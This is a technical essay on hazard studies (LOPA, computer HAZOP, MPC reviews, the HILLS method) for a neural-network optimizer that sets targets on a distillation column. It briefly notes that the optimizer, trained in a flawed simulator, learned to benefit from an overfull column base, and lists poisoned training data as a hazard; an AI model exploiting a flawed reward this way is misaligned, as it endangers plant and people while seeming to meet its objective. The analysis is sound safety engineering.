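A stuck level transmitter is a more familiar failure with a worse result. If the transmitter sticks at 55%, an ordinary level loop with a setpoint of 50% would have a small, constant error, and its integral term would keep raising the draw until the base ran dry or the valve was fully open. An engineer can predict that outcome by hand. The optimizer, however, receives one frozen reading alongside 39 that still change, and its training envelope contains no faulty readings. The team can find out what it does only by running the model on such readings.

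If the controller produces the 2 t/h imbalance, the base goes from half full to 90% full in 72 minutes and is full after 90 minutes. The alarm does not sound because it uses the same transmitter, and the screen still shows 55%. There is no high-level trip. An operator might notice that the flows don't add up, but the team has no safeguard it can credit on this row.

Under IEC's rule for trips, a device should not serve both a trip and a control loop if its failure would upset the loop and so require the trip to act, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The same reasoning applies to the column's alarm, although it is not a trip, because the failed device both creates the demand and disables the response to it.

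A strict ban on double jeopardy could lead the team to leave out this row. The transmitter may have stuck days earlier, when the flows balanced and the frozen reading looked plausible. The later imbalance is a second event, so someone in the meeting may object that the team is combining two failures. *Unrevealed Failures of Safeguards Used in Process Hazard Analysis* distinguishes double jeopardy from faults that can persist without the operators' knowledge, and includes control systems among the equipment that can have such faults. The team should treat the stuck transmitter as a condition that may already exist when the optimizer makes its mistake.

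The team can also split the optimizer's errors into two rows, one for errors made with good readings and one for errors made with a bad level reading. The alarm would work in the first row, so the team could arguably credit it there if the operator has time to act. A single row labelled "level control fails" includes the transmitter, so the alarm gets no credit.

### What the assumed demand rate changes

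Suppose the team recommends a high-level trip at 90%, with its own transmitter and valve, that fails to act once in 100 demands. A demand is any occasion when the level reaches 90%. The expected number of overfilled columns a year is the demand rate multiplied by the trip's chance of failure:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

1 × 0.01 = 0.01

The first line gives one overfill in 1,000 years, and the second gives one in 100 years. The lines differ only in the assumption about the controller, with the same trip in both. If the company's target is one overfill in 1,000 years, the higher demand rate requires a trip that fails only once in 1,000 demands. This raises the required safety integrity level on IEC's scale from 1 to 2.

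The multiplication stops working when demands become frequent, because the trip's own failure rate then limits how often overfills can happen. GE's *Performing LOPA* puts the boundary of "low demand" at one a year, so the second line is already at that boundary. Suppose the trip breaks once in 50 years on average and the plant tests it once a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, which gives the 1-in-100 chance of failure. At ten demands a year, multiplying would predict an overfill every ten years. But if the plant repairs the trip after each overfill, overfills can't happen more often than the trip breaks, which is once in 50 years.

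Adding up causes can push a trip's calculated demand rate over this boundary. Three flow loops, the level transmitter and the optimizer, at 0.1 a year each, give 0.5 demands a year. If the optimizer is instead counted at 1 a year, the total is 1.4, which is over the boundary. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) warns that such sums can be unrealistic in complex scenarios. The warning is reasonable for the flow loops, because 0.1 is already pessimistic for them. It holds for the optimizer only if 0.1 is also pessimistic for a learned controller.

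### Whether anyone can justify the rate

The standard sets 0.1 a year as the lowest failure rate that a team may assume for a control system without designing it as a safety system. The figure is a limit rather than a rate that applies to every control system. Marszal considers it conservative for ordinary loops because he compares it with statistics on random hardware failures. It may be just as conservative for a learned optimizer's hardware failures, such as broken servers and lost signals. Those statistics do not cover errors that come from what the optimizer learned, so a team needs a separate argument for the rate of those errors.

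Those errors are systematic, unlike the random failures of parts that wear out. With fixed weights and no deliberate randomness, the optimizer gives the same targets whenever it receives the same readings. If it mishandles a certain change in feed, it will do so every time that change arrives under the same conditions, so the demand rate is the frequency of the change. With the same optimizer, the rate is 0.1 per year at a plant where the change occurs once in ten years, and 12 per year at a plant that switches to a supplier whose feed varies that way every month. IEC acknowledges, for trips, that many such systematic causes "can only be assessed qualitatively".

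Operating experience could support a failure rate for the controller, but only slowly. If dangerous errors did occur at random, T years without one would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T. Supporting a rate of 0.1 a year would therefore take 30 years without a dangerous error. Ten similar columns could collect that experience in three years if they all ran the same version of the model under similar conditions. Retraining would restart the count unless somebody could show that the new version behaves like the old one in the conditions that matter for safety.

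A simulator can run 30 years of operation in much less time, which can help engineers find the feed changes that the optimizer mishandles. Plant records can then suggest how often those changes occur. But the result omits anything the simulator doesn't model, such as liquid backing up onto the trays or a transmitter that sticks. It also depends on how often the engineers chose to simulate each upset, and that frequency may be a guess.

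The team still has to record a demand rate, because IEC requires the trip's specification to state the assumed sources of demand and their rate. For a new optimizer, 1 a year is easier to defend than 0.1, though it is also a judgement. If the team can name an upset that the optimizer mishandles and that occurs more than once a year, it should use that upset's frequency. A higher assumed rate calls for a more reliable trip, which costs more, but the plant would need that reliability if the lower estimate turned out to be too low.

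The plant can check the assumption by counting how often the level reaches 90%. If the true rate were 0.1 a year and demands arrived at random, the chance of exactly one demand in the first year would be about one in eleven, so a single demand would prove little. The chance of two or more would be about one in 200, so the team should reopen the study if that happens.

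## Running a computer or control HAZOP on a learned controller

A team running a process HAZOP can record "the optimizer sets the wrong targets" as a cause without explaining it. In a computer or control HAZOP (CHAZOP), the team looks for the explanation in the control system's signals, computers, messages and programs. Engineers developed the method for programs written by people, so some of its questions are about logic that the optimizer does not have.

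### How the method developed

The terms "computer HAZOP" and "control HAZOP" cover at least two procedures. ICI, which invented HAZOP, used a checklist. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, reports that ICI derived it from its database of incidents and had applied it to all new programmable controllers on its sites since 1988. The questions covered matters such as power supply and control of code, and Pumfrey thought them too general for analysing what a program does. The first edition of the international HAZOP standard (IEC, 2001) excludes checklists from the term "HAZOP".

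The other procedure applies guidewords to the control system. Pumfrey dates the first such proposal outside ICI to a short 1992 paper by J. V. Earthy. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) credit CHAZOP to Andow, who wrote guidance for HSE in 1991. Earthy proposed starting with the interfaces between processor, storage and peripherals, then moving to data flow diagrams, which show what information passes between the parts of a program.

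Burns and Pitblado followed in 1993 with three linked studies. The first was a conventional HAZOP of the plant. The second applied "no", "more", "less" and "wrong" to the signals and actions of the control computers, and the third covered the information operators receive and what they do with it. Pumfrey complains that the paper is unclear about whether the second study concerns signals inside the control system or only those crossing its boundary. He found the version Chudleigh described for the firm Cambridge Consultants more specific. It used data flow diagrams and a table of which guidewords fit which parameters, and it covered the processing steps as well as the flows between them.

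Cambridge Consultants then wrote Defence Standard 00-58 for the British military, which could require suppliers to use HAZOP but had not explained how to apply it to computers. The standard has two parts, neither of which is current. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics Part 1* (1996) contains the requirements. Its *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000) gives guidance, with sections on design representation, attributes and guidewords.

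Defence Standard 00-58 kept the traditional guidewords. IEC's 2001 edition lists seven basic ones ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than") and four for time and order ("early", "late", "before" and "after"). Pumfrey, who commented on drafts of the defence standard, replaced them with five in his own method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). He treats each piece of information as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time. It can go wrong in these ways:

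- omission: the information never arrives;
- commission: it arrives when the system does not need it;
- early: it arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to another event;
- late: it arrives too late, in either sense;
- value: it arrives with the wrong content.

Pumfrey first used a longer table with separate prompts for each type of message and data. A trial team found it a hindrance and kept stopping to revise it. He had also split wrong values into detectable and undetectable, but the team could not agree whether "detectable" meant that someone could build a check or that the design already had one. The final method records detection in its own column, because a missing or late message can also go unnoticed.

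### Three stages, starting with the hardware

These methods differ in their order of work, but a plant can combine them in three stages. It should not begin with the program and leave the hardware to someone else. Pumfrey tried this but gave it up when studying a car braking system with three processors. Some of the system's safety features depended on when tasks ran and on several rounds of messages between the processors, so a study of the program alone would have missed important causes.

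The first stage covers hardware, power, and inputs and outputs. The team can take its nodes from HSE's list of what makes up a control system, which includes the sensors and actuators, the logic, utilities such as electricity and instrument air, and surroundings that may be hot, damp or electrically noisy. Checklist questions suit the equipment. For example, the team asks what happens to each output if a power feed fails, and how the operators would know. For individual signals, it can use Burns and Pitblado's four words.

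Communications and system software come next. The nodes are the operating system, the clock, the stored files and the messages between computers. SHARD's five guide words suit the messages well. Each word can suggest several deviations, and their effects may differ. For example, an omission might mean losing one message, every third message, or all messages after a certain time.

The team also needs to know what the receiving program does when a message is missing. Pumfrey contrasts a channel, where the receiver waits for new data, with a pool, where it reads whatever value the sender last stored. If the sender to a pool stops, the receiver keeps using old data and may calculate an output that is correct for those data but wrong for the plant. Because the missing message has led to a wrong value, a team that looks only at the output may search for an error in the calculation.

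In the third stage, the team studies the application logic. The nodes are the steps of any automatic sequence and the function blocks, which are standard pieces of control logic such as a PID calculation or a comparison with a limit. The team applies SHARD's guide words to each block's output, and "before" and "after" to the steps. According to Pumfrey, Defence Standard 00-58 recommends working from inputs to outputs. He recommends the reverse, because a computer can harm the plant only through its outputs. If no deviation in an output is hazardous, the flows that feed only that output need very little study.

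The team then reads the logic to find a cause for each deviation. Pumfrey allows the team to drop a deviation that has no plausible cause, as long as it records the reason.

### What trials on conventional software found

Pumfrey's trials, mostly with British Aerospace companies, provide some evidence that the guidewords find real problems. In one, a team of five studied part of an aircraft's electronics that had already been through a hazard analysis. In two days the team covered only seven information flows, but for those it found every safety-related failure that the earlier analysis had listed and confirmed a suspected hazard that the analysis had not listed. The comparison was not independent, because some members had worked on the earlier analysis. They also expected the new method to cost substantially more.

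The work on the braking system took about 300 hours and covered 73 deviations in nine flows. Pumfrey and a colleague repeated much of it at least twice because they kept changing the design in response to what they found. When one of them worked alone, less got done per hour, and checking the results took almost as long as working together would have. For detailed design, Pumfrey came to prefer pairs to full teams, whose members became bored with repetitive analysis.

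In a trial at British Aerospace Airbus, a SHARD study found a problem that the developers had discovered only when they tested the equipment on a rig. The study cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the cost figures, and thinks it more realistic to conclude that SHARD cost about as much as comparable methods.

None of these trials shows how many hazards the method misses. Pumfrey explains that this is hard to measure because a team that tries two methods on the same system carries ideas from the first to the second, and separate teams differ in skill. Accidents are too rare to provide a measure. By 1999, SHARD had not been used in earnest on a live project.

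Broomfield (1997), in *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*, judged the hazard techniques available at the time "not proven for software systems". He built his own method from more than 300 computer-related incidents and applied it to a printing machine and a water treatment plant. One of the limitations he listed was that nobody had proved the method's framework complete. A CHAZOP team therefore starts with methods that have found faults in conventional software, but nobody has measured how often they succeed.

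### Hardware and messages around the optimizer

For the column, the first two stages cover the server, its power supply and stored files, the message that carries 40 readings to the server, and the message that returns three flow targets to the DCS. None of the questions in these stages depends on how the software was written or trained.

If the server loses power, each flow loop keeps its last target, so nothing moves at first, but the level in the column's base is no longer controlled. If the feed then rises from 28 to 30 t/h, the base fills as slowly as it did after the optimizer's three small changes, and the 80% alarm sounds after 54 minutes. A lost link to the DCS has the same effect. A watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when no new targets have arrived for, say, three minutes, would give the operator most of those 54 minutes to act.

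A program can stall without triggering the watchdog. Suppose the program that copies readings into the server's memory (Pumfrey's pool) stops while the one that runs the model continues. The model reads the same 40 numbers every minute and, because its weights are fixed, calculates the same three targets. The watchdog does not respond because the DCS still receives fresh messages on time. The operators are better off than with a stuck level transmitter, because the DCS still has the true level and its alarm still works. The remedy is to timestamp each set of readings and have the server reject any set more than two minutes old.

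Messages can also arrive late and all together. During a break in the link, network equipment may store the optimizer's messages and deliver them when the link recovers. If the programmer applied the 2% move limit to each message rather than each minute, 40 stored messages would allow 40 moves at once. That is enough to take the reflux, steam and draw from their normal values to the worst clamps for a rising level:

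28 + 30 − (5 × 4) − 5 = 33 t/h

At that rate, the level goes from 50% to 90% in a little over four minutes. The process HAZOP's figure was 16 minutes, based on the assumption that each target moves only once a minute. The fault is in a few lines of ordinary DCS logic, and a reviewer can find it by reading them.

After a restart, the optimizer may act on old readings. Suppose the server restarts with readings saved eight hours earlier, when the feed was 24 t/h and a draw of 6 t/h kept the base level steady. The optimizer starts to lower the draw target from 10 t/h towards 6. If fresh readings arrive a minute later, it has made only one small wrong move. If the copying program fails to restart, the draw falls to 6 t/h and the level reaches 90% in about 50 minutes. The server should therefore start in advisory mode and stay there until it has current readings and an operator switches it to automatic.

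ICI's question about control of code also applies to learned controllers. After a disk failure, a technician might restore last month's model file from a backup. The server can prevent this file from running by computing its checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and rejecting any file whose checksum differs from the approved one. Such a mistake is harder to investigate with a learned controller than with written logic. An engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line, but retraining can change almost every weight in a model, so the engineer has to run both versions on the same readings and compare their targets.

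Input wiring needs a similar adjustment. Written logic usually refers to a reading by name, whereas a network identifies it by its position in a list. If someone edits the list and two tray temperatures swap places, the program still runs and every number looks plausible. The engineers can test for this by changing each of the 40 readings at its source, one at a time, and checking which of the model's inputs changes.

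### Application logic with nothing to read

Part of the server's application software is still written code, which the team can read in full. It converts units, fills gaps in the data, passes the readings to the model and sends out the results. One line might, for example, replace a missing temperature with zero. A reviewer would see this and ask what the model does when a hot tray appears to be at 0°C, far outside the training envelope.

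The model itself has no function blocks and no sequence, so the team cannot apply "before" and "after" to it. The team can still apply "early", "late" and "value" to the three targets the model produces. For example, "the draw rises too late" is a valid deviation, and the team can find its consequence from the mass balance. However, the team can no longer trace the deviation to a cause in the logic.

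IEC's 2001 edition requires an accurate and complete design representation before a study begins. In one sense, the model file meets this requirement better than most drawings, because the file and the code that runs it together determine every target the optimizer can send. But IEC also expects the representation to convey each part's function, which a list of weights does not do.

This undermines the rule for dropping deviations. Engineers who read a function block carefully and find no way for it to close a valve early have some reason to move on. Inspecting the optimizer's weights gives them no such reason, because they can't tell from the weights whether it could lower the draw too far. Unless tests or a proof rule out a wrong target, the team has to fall back on the worst-clamp assumption from the process HAZOP.

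That assumption is cautious, but it can lead to over-engineering. Pumfrey noticed the same problem in functional failure analysis, an older method that lists how a function might fail without looking for causes. Analysts using it have no grounds for discarding any failure, so they have to deal with all of them.

SHARD's guidewords are also weakest for wrong values. Pumfrey offered several variants of omission and commission but no general prompts for wrong values, because he found them too specific to each application. On the column, "value" covers both a draw target of 50 t/h, which the clamps would stop, and three ordinary targets that together slowly fill the base. The process engineers have to think of the second case themselves.

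### The worksheet and the claim that CHAZOP is obsolete

A short worksheet for the optimizer might look like this:

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | Omission: no targets | Power feed fails | Last targets stay; nothing controls the level | Add a watchdog alarm in the DCS |
| Model inputs | Value: two temperatures swapped | Error in the input list | Plausible but wrong targets | Test every input from its source |
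| Readings sent to the server | Omission: no new readings | Copying program stalls | Same targets every minute, on time | Reject readings over two minutes old |
| Targets sent to the DCS | Late: many arrive together | Network stores messages | Targets may jump across their ranges | Limit moves per minute; discard old messages |
| Server restart | Value: old readings | Server restores a saved state | Targets suit an earlier feed | Restart in advisory mode |
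| Model file | Value: wrong version | Technician restores an old backup | Behaviour that the team has not studied | Check the file before it runs |
| Data conversion code | Value: zero for a missing reading | Line in the written code | Model runs outside its training envelope | Stop the optimizer and alert the operator |
| Trained model | Value: targets in range but out of balance | Not visible in the weights | Base slowly fills or empties | Test the model; add an independent high-level trip |

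Qi and colleagues state in their introduction that the new character of machine learning makes conventional methods obsolete, including HAZOP, CHAZOP, and Burns and Pitblado's version of HAZOP. They offer their own method, HILLS, for systems with learned parts.

The first seven rows of the worksheet contradict this. Each comes from a question engineers were already asking about conventional computers, and each has a cause the team can find and an action someone can check. Qi and colleagues keep such questions in their analysis of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. The top level of that analysis largely follows HAZOP and includes lost and corrupted sensor data, hardware breakdown and a monitor for the camera's health.

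The last row gives their claim some support, since CHAZOP identifies the deviation and its effect but does not explain the cause. The count of seven rows to one does not measure risk, because a watchdog or a checksum can deal with most of the platform faults, whereas the unbalanced targets could recur whenever the feed changes in a certain way.

CHAZOP also starts from the installed system, so it has no node for anything that happened during training. Qi and colleagues trace poor predictions to mislabelled or missing data, which a review of the vehicle's computers alone would not reveal. Similarly, studying the server would not reveal the error in the column's simulator, which stops the level at 100% and so let the optimizer benefit from an overfull base.

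These are reasons to add to CHAZOP rather than drop it. A plant that skipped it because its controller was learned would miss the first seven faults. Examining the network more closely would not reveal them, because they are all outside it.

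## What hazard reviews of model predictive control offer as precedent

The deviation in the last row of the optimizer's worksheet, in which ordinary-looking targets slowly fill the base, could occur without a neural network. Any program that sets several targets at once could cause it, and plants have run such programs since the 1970s. The main kind is model predictive control (MPC), so hazard reviews of MPC are the nearest precedent for studying a learned optimizer.

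### How MPC works

Every minute or so, an MPC predicts how the plant's measurements will change over a set period if it makes no further moves. It then searches for a sequence of moves that brings the predictions close to their targets while keeping the moves and the predicted measurements within limits. It applies only the first move, takes new measurements and starts again.

Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*, give a version with one input, one output and a single prediction J steps ahead:

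Δu = (y_sp − ŷ°) / S_J

Δu is the move, y_sp is the target, and ŷ° is the value the model predicts if the controller makes no move. S_J is the change the model predicts J steps after a one-unit move. If the model predicts 94% purity for the column's top product without a move, the target is 95%, and S_J is 0.5 percentage points per t/h of reflux, the controller raises the reflux by 2 t/h.

Engineers can store the model as a list of such numbers. One of the textbook's examples uses 80 numbers for a single input and output. The effect is zero for three minutes, 0.32 after four, 3.39 after 20 and 4.97 after 80. Slides from an AIChE webcast describe most industrial models as empirical, meaning engineers change the running plant's inputs and fit a model to the response. An MPC is therefore also partly learned from data.

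Because no model is exact, the controller compares its last prediction with the latest measurement. It usually adds the difference to all its future predictions, as if a steady outside disturbance had caused the mismatch.

Plants adopt MPC mostly to make more money. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, explain that a plant often earns most where several of its limits meet, and that steadier control lets operators run closer to those limits. Shell Oil had a first application in 1973. Another early installation, on a large refinery distillation column, reportedly earned $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of the lighter product. The PID loops in the DCS still move the valves, so a plant can add MPC without replacing those loops. The survey, based mainly on vendors' figures, counted over 4,500 applications by the end of 1999. Lu (2014),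 in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control*, a talk for the vendor Honeywell, put the total close to 10,000.

### A thin published record

Little has been published on how to review these installations, despite their number. General guidance covers control systems without going into MPC. In Australia, the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) call for a HAZOP at the detailed design stage that covers, particularly, the operating and safety control systems. AIChE's *Guidelines for Safe Automation of Chemical Processes* (1993) set out a general philosophy based on independent layers of safety.

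The American Petroleum Institute (API) published a guide to this kind of software, which the industry calls advanced process control, in 2013 and reissued it as current in 2024. The eight chapters of the *Guide to Advanced Control Systems* have titles on such matters as justification, projects, design and maintenance, but none on hazards.

Operating companies seem to handle safety within the project. The trade publisher Digital Refining lists safety staff among the people an advanced control project needs, with the job of ensuring that management of change (the formal review of plant modifications) secures communication and approvals. Lecture slides from the Norwegian oil company Statoil, now Equinor, describe a more technical sequence: engineers judge the model after plant tests, tune the controller in simulation, and then activate it "step by step and with care" while trying different combinations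 of constraints. They also train the control room operators. These steps could expose many of the faults a hazard study looks for, but they don't produce a worksheet linking each fault to a consequence and a safeguard.

Researchers have more often used MPC to improve safety than reviewed MPC itself for hazards. Marques and Alvarez (2023) turn HAZOP findings into constraints for the controller in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*. *Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control* describes a simulation of refinery units involved in the Torrance explosion, with an MPC added to test whether it could handle the disturbance.

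Accidents that investigators attribute to an MPC are also hard to find. This is only weak evidence that MPC is safe, because an investigator could record a bad set of targets as a control failure or an operator's mistake.

### What a review team can ask

Practitioners' accounts of everyday trouble with MPC still give a team many questions to ask. Limits are a good place to start, because an MPC may drive the plant right up to them. If an operator types 95% instead of 75% as the upper limit on the base level, and a fuller base is more profitable, the MPC will fill the base to 95%. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, describe a similar slip from their refinery work, in which an operator entered 99 instead of 9 for a valve opening and the DCS applied the value at once. Even if the operator corrects such an error immediately, it can upset production for hours.

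The review team should also ask about inferred measurements. An MPC may calculate purity from tray temperatures and pressure because an analyser is too slow. If a temperature sensor drifts, the MPC keeps the calculated purity on target while the real purity moves away. If the sensor fails outright, the software may drop that measurement and continue with the rest. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, warn that a large controller is then likely to make unexpected moves, because it recalculates the best operating point from the remaining variables. They suggest several smaller controllers may be easier to predict.

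The best operating point can also jump when no sensor has failed. Suppose two columns share 12 t/h of steam, and neither can take more than 10. If a tonne of steam earns $30 in column A and $29 in column B, the best split is 10 t/h for A and 2 for B. If the value in B rises to $31, the best split is 2 for A and 10 for B, so a $2 change moves 8 t/h of steam from one column to the other while both stay within their limits. A review team can look for such jumps by changing prices and limits slightly and solving the optimization again.

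Operators may not notice when the MPC stops and control drops back to the basic loops. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators "easily and quickly lose the feeling" for how far to move things once the MPC is out of service. Krebsbach and Musliner say that operators usually switch advanced control off during an upset, by which time it has pushed the plant into a far corner of its operating range, so the operator takes over close to what they call a cliff. The team behind the French accident database ARIA (2015) wants operators to keep a central role because they can detect dangerous situations that a controller probably cannot, but that only helps if they know what is in control. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied operators' tasks and designed a display to support them, but a review team can start with a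 drill in which someone stops the MPC and times how long the operator takes to notice.

### When the model has the wrong sign

The fault most specific to MPC is a gain of the wrong sign. A gain is how much a measurement eventually changes when an input changes by one unit. In a distillation column, more reflux normally makes the top product purer. But if the column floods, liquid backs up on the trays and the separation gets worse, so more reflux can make the product less pure.

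Suppose an MPC with the same clamps replaces the learned optimizer. In its model, each extra t/h of reflux raises purity by 0.5 points, but fouled trays have made the column flood, so each extra t/h actually lowers purity by 0.5 points. The target is 95% purity, the reflux starts at 22 t/h, and for simplicity the purity settles before each new correction.

| Correction | Purity before | Reflux move | Purity expected | Purity reached |
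|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | +2 t/h | 95% | 93% |
| 2 | 93% | +4 t/h | 95% | 91% |
| 3 | 91% | +2 t/h (+8 without the clamp) | 92% | 90% |

After the first move, the model predicts 95% and the analyser shows 93%. The controller should cut the reflux, but it treats the two-point shortfall as an outside disturbance and doubles its correction. By the third correction, the reflux has reached its 30 t/h clamp and stays there, which keeps the column flooded.

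Until the clamp intervenes, each error follows from the last:

next error = error × (1 − g/m)

Here g is the plant's true gain and m is the model's. With g = −0.5 and m = 0.5, the error doubles with each correction. If the true gain were +0.25, the model would be wrong by a factor of two, but the error would still halve each time. In this simple controller, the error dies away if the true gain is between zero and twice the model's.

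Gentler tuning would slow the error's growth but not stop it. If the controller made only a tenth of each calculated move, the error would grow by 10% per correction and double after just over seven corrections. This would give an operator more time but make the trend harder to spot.

Krebsbach and Musliner studied a reversal like this in a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products over hot catalyst. An ordinary temperature loop added catalyst whenever the reactor cooled. When a blower fault cut off half the combustion air, the temperature fell, and adding catalyst would have lowered it further. The plant's written procedure called for operators to enter a falsely low temperature setpoint to stop the loop from adding more. The loop, though not MPC, relied on the same kind of assumption, that a correction which works in normal conditions will work in all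 conditions.

### Whether unchanged clamps and trips make a new study unnecessary

An engineer could reasonably argue that an MPC needs no study of its own, because it can only send targets that an operator could already have entered. The valves, clamps, alarms and trips are unchanged, and the original HAZOP already covered the failure of each loop. In HSE's *Control systems*, a control system counts as safety-related if, for example, it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard, and an MPC that only improves profit does not do that. The MPC may even improve safety, since steadier control keeps the plant away from some upsets. *General Objectives and Benefits of an Advanced Process Control System* lists increased plant safety among the aims of such projects.

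The weak point is that the original HAZOP may have covered the column only one loop at a time. Suppose the team found that a closed draw valve leaves four minutes after the 80% alarm, and accepted that as just enough time to respond. An MPC that moves all three targets toward their worst clamps would leave only two minutes, even though no clamp has changed.

Running closer to the limits can also make the trips act more often. Suppose the column used to run at 4 bar, and once a year a partial loss of cooling raised the pressure by 1.6 bar before operators corrected it, to a peak of 5.6 bar. The trip is set at 6 bar, so it did not act. If the MPC raises the normal pressure to 4.5 bar so that the column can handle more feed, the same upset takes the pressure to 6.1 bar and triggers the trip. This adds one demand a year on a trip that has not changed. The MPC might also prevent dozens of smaller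 swings in the same year, so the claim that it makes the plant steadier could still be true.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires management of change when a plant modifies the technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process. Under the guidance on throughput changes in OSHA's *VPP Application Supplement A*, the plant must complete this procedure whether or not the change turns out to affect safety. A plant therefore cannot skip the review on the grounds that the trips are unchanged, though the review may find that they are. The rule does not specify whether the review should be a short form or a full HAZOP.

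A short review is enough if the original HAZOP considered all the targets reaching their worst clamps at the same time, and if its response times and demand rates still hold at the new operating point. Few studies that examined one loop at a time will meet both conditions, so most plants should at least reopen the affected rows. The same conditions apply to a learned optimizer, but the team will find it harder to show that anything less severe than the worst clamp is realistic.

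### What carries over to a network

The questions transfer well, but some of the ways of answering them do not:

| Question | Check on an MPC | Check on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Is a limit wrong? | Compare the configured limits with the hazard study | Do the same for the clamps; test any limit that appeared only in the reward |
| What happens when a reading fails? | See which variables drop out, then solve again | Run the model on faulty readings |
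| Could a gain have the wrong sign? | Read the gains and ask when each would reverse | Change one reading at a time and record the targets, under many conditions |
| Could the targets jump? | Vary prices and limits slightly | Search for small changes in readings that cause large changes in targets |
| Will operators notice a dropout? | Hold a drill | Hold the same drill |

The largest difference is in the row on gains. Forbes and colleagues report that practitioners commonly choose models with only a gain, a delay and a time constant for each pair of variables, even if a more complicated model would fit better. Someone who is not a control expert can then judge whether the numbers are plausible. An MPC on the column with three targets and three controlled measurements would have about 27 of these numbers, and a process engineer would immediately question a negative gain from reflux to purity.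 Even the small network described earlier has 5,569 numbers, none of which is a gain.

An engineer can estimate how strongly a network's targets respond to each reading, but the estimate holds only near the conditions tested. It also describes how the controller reacts, whereas an MPC's gain describes how the controller's model expects the column to respond, which a plant test can contradict. Seborg and colleagues mention that some MPCs use a neural network as the process model. A reviewer of such an MPC can still read its limits but no longer has a simple table of gains.

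An MPC can be unsafe even when its gains can be printed. In the flooding example, the printed gain of +0.5 would have passed inspection because it was right for a healthy column. But seeing it lets the team ask the process engineer when more reflux would make the product worse. Printed gains also go out of date. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Process Control* cites several articles reporting that, after 18 to 24 months, more than half of advanced control installations had been removed or performed no better than before installation. A primary reason was that the process had drifted away from the model.

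According to Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers*, plants ran constrained MPC successfully for almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous proof of its stability. Supporters of learned controllers could cite this as a precedent for not waiting for theory, but during those decades engineers could read the MPC model and compare its predictions with what the plant did. Badgwell and Bartusiak now list "nominally stable" among five requirements for industrial control technology. Nominal stability means stability when the model is correct, so a proof of it would not have covered the flooding column either.

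An MPC continues that comparison while it runs. After the first correction in the flooding example, the purity was two points below the prediction and had moved in the wrong direction. That mismatch is enough to trigger an alarm. A network that turns readings directly into targets makes no prediction to check. Engineers can recover part of this check by running a separate process model beside the network and alerting the operator when the column's behavior departs from the model's predictions.

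## Building a list of deviations for a neural network controller

A neural network has no table of gains to check, so a team studying one has to write its own list of what could go wrong. Several researchers have adapted HAZOP's guidewords to machine learning, but many of them had cameras in mind, so the team has to do some work to adapt the guidewords to a process controller.

### HILLS, a HAZOP in three levels

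HILLS is the fullest of these lists, and Qi and colleagues tested it on their underwater vehicle. They divide the system into three levels and run a separate HAZOP on each. The system level covers the vehicle as installed, the ML-lifecycle level covers how the model is built, and the inner-ML level covers the model's internal structure. Deviations at the two lower levels lead only to what they call latent hazards, because a wrong label in the training data causes no harm until the vehicle acts on it.

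The example has eleven nodes:

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| ML-lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inner-ML | Feature extracting; object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers. Localisation does not fit well at its assigned level because the vehicle works out its position while running, not during development.

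At the system level, the ordinary guidewords mostly still work. For the lifecycle level, Qi and colleagues redefine three of them. "Part of" now means an incomplete structure, definition or setting, "less" means a smaller amount of data, and "more" means a large amount. They also add five guidewords for the two lower levels:

- wrong: a setting or data value is wrong;
- invalid: a value or data flow is invalid and may conflict with other components;
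- incomplete: a data value is incomplete;
- perturbed: an outside attacker has altered the data;
- incapable: nobody can label part of the data.

These rows, slightly reworded, give an idea of the worksheets:

| Node | Deviation | Effect | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data transmission | No action | Erratic path | Camera data briefly lost | Acoustic guidance as a second sensor |
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Mistake by the person labelling | Check labels against the true answer |
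| Labelling | Incapable label | Low accuracy | Incomplete data | The same check |
| Data preprocessing | Part of data cleaning | Wrong data ranges | Unfinished cleaning | Check the range of values |
| Data collection | Attacked | Poisoned training data | Contaminated input | Trace where the data came from |
| Feature extracting | Wrong extracting | Lost image information | Unsuitable setting in a layer that shrinks the image | Choose another type of layer |

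The paper prints only part of its worksheets, and none of the printed rows uses "less", "more", "invalid" or "incomplete". This makes it hard to tell what "more" adds, since a large amount of data is usually welcome. The paper also doesn't compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so the example shows that the method produces sensible rows, but not how many hazards it finds or misses.

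Linking the levels is the least developed part. If the same guideword appears at two levels, such as in "no action" and "no localisation", the analysts ask whether one deviation causes the other. Qi and colleagues admit that this works only when analysts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to causes and effects, but its probabilities are illustrative.

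The example covers only image recognition, which is its larger limitation for a process plant. The vehicle project also used deep reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, which is much closer to what the column's optimizer does, but the paper omits the planner for lack of space.

The optimizer learned from a reward in a simulator, so it has no labels. The closest equivalent to a wrong label is a reward that scores a bad state as good, as the column's reward did with an overfull base. A state the reward cannot score is closest to data that nobody can label. For example, the reward cannot score liquid backing up onto the trays because the simulator never produces it.

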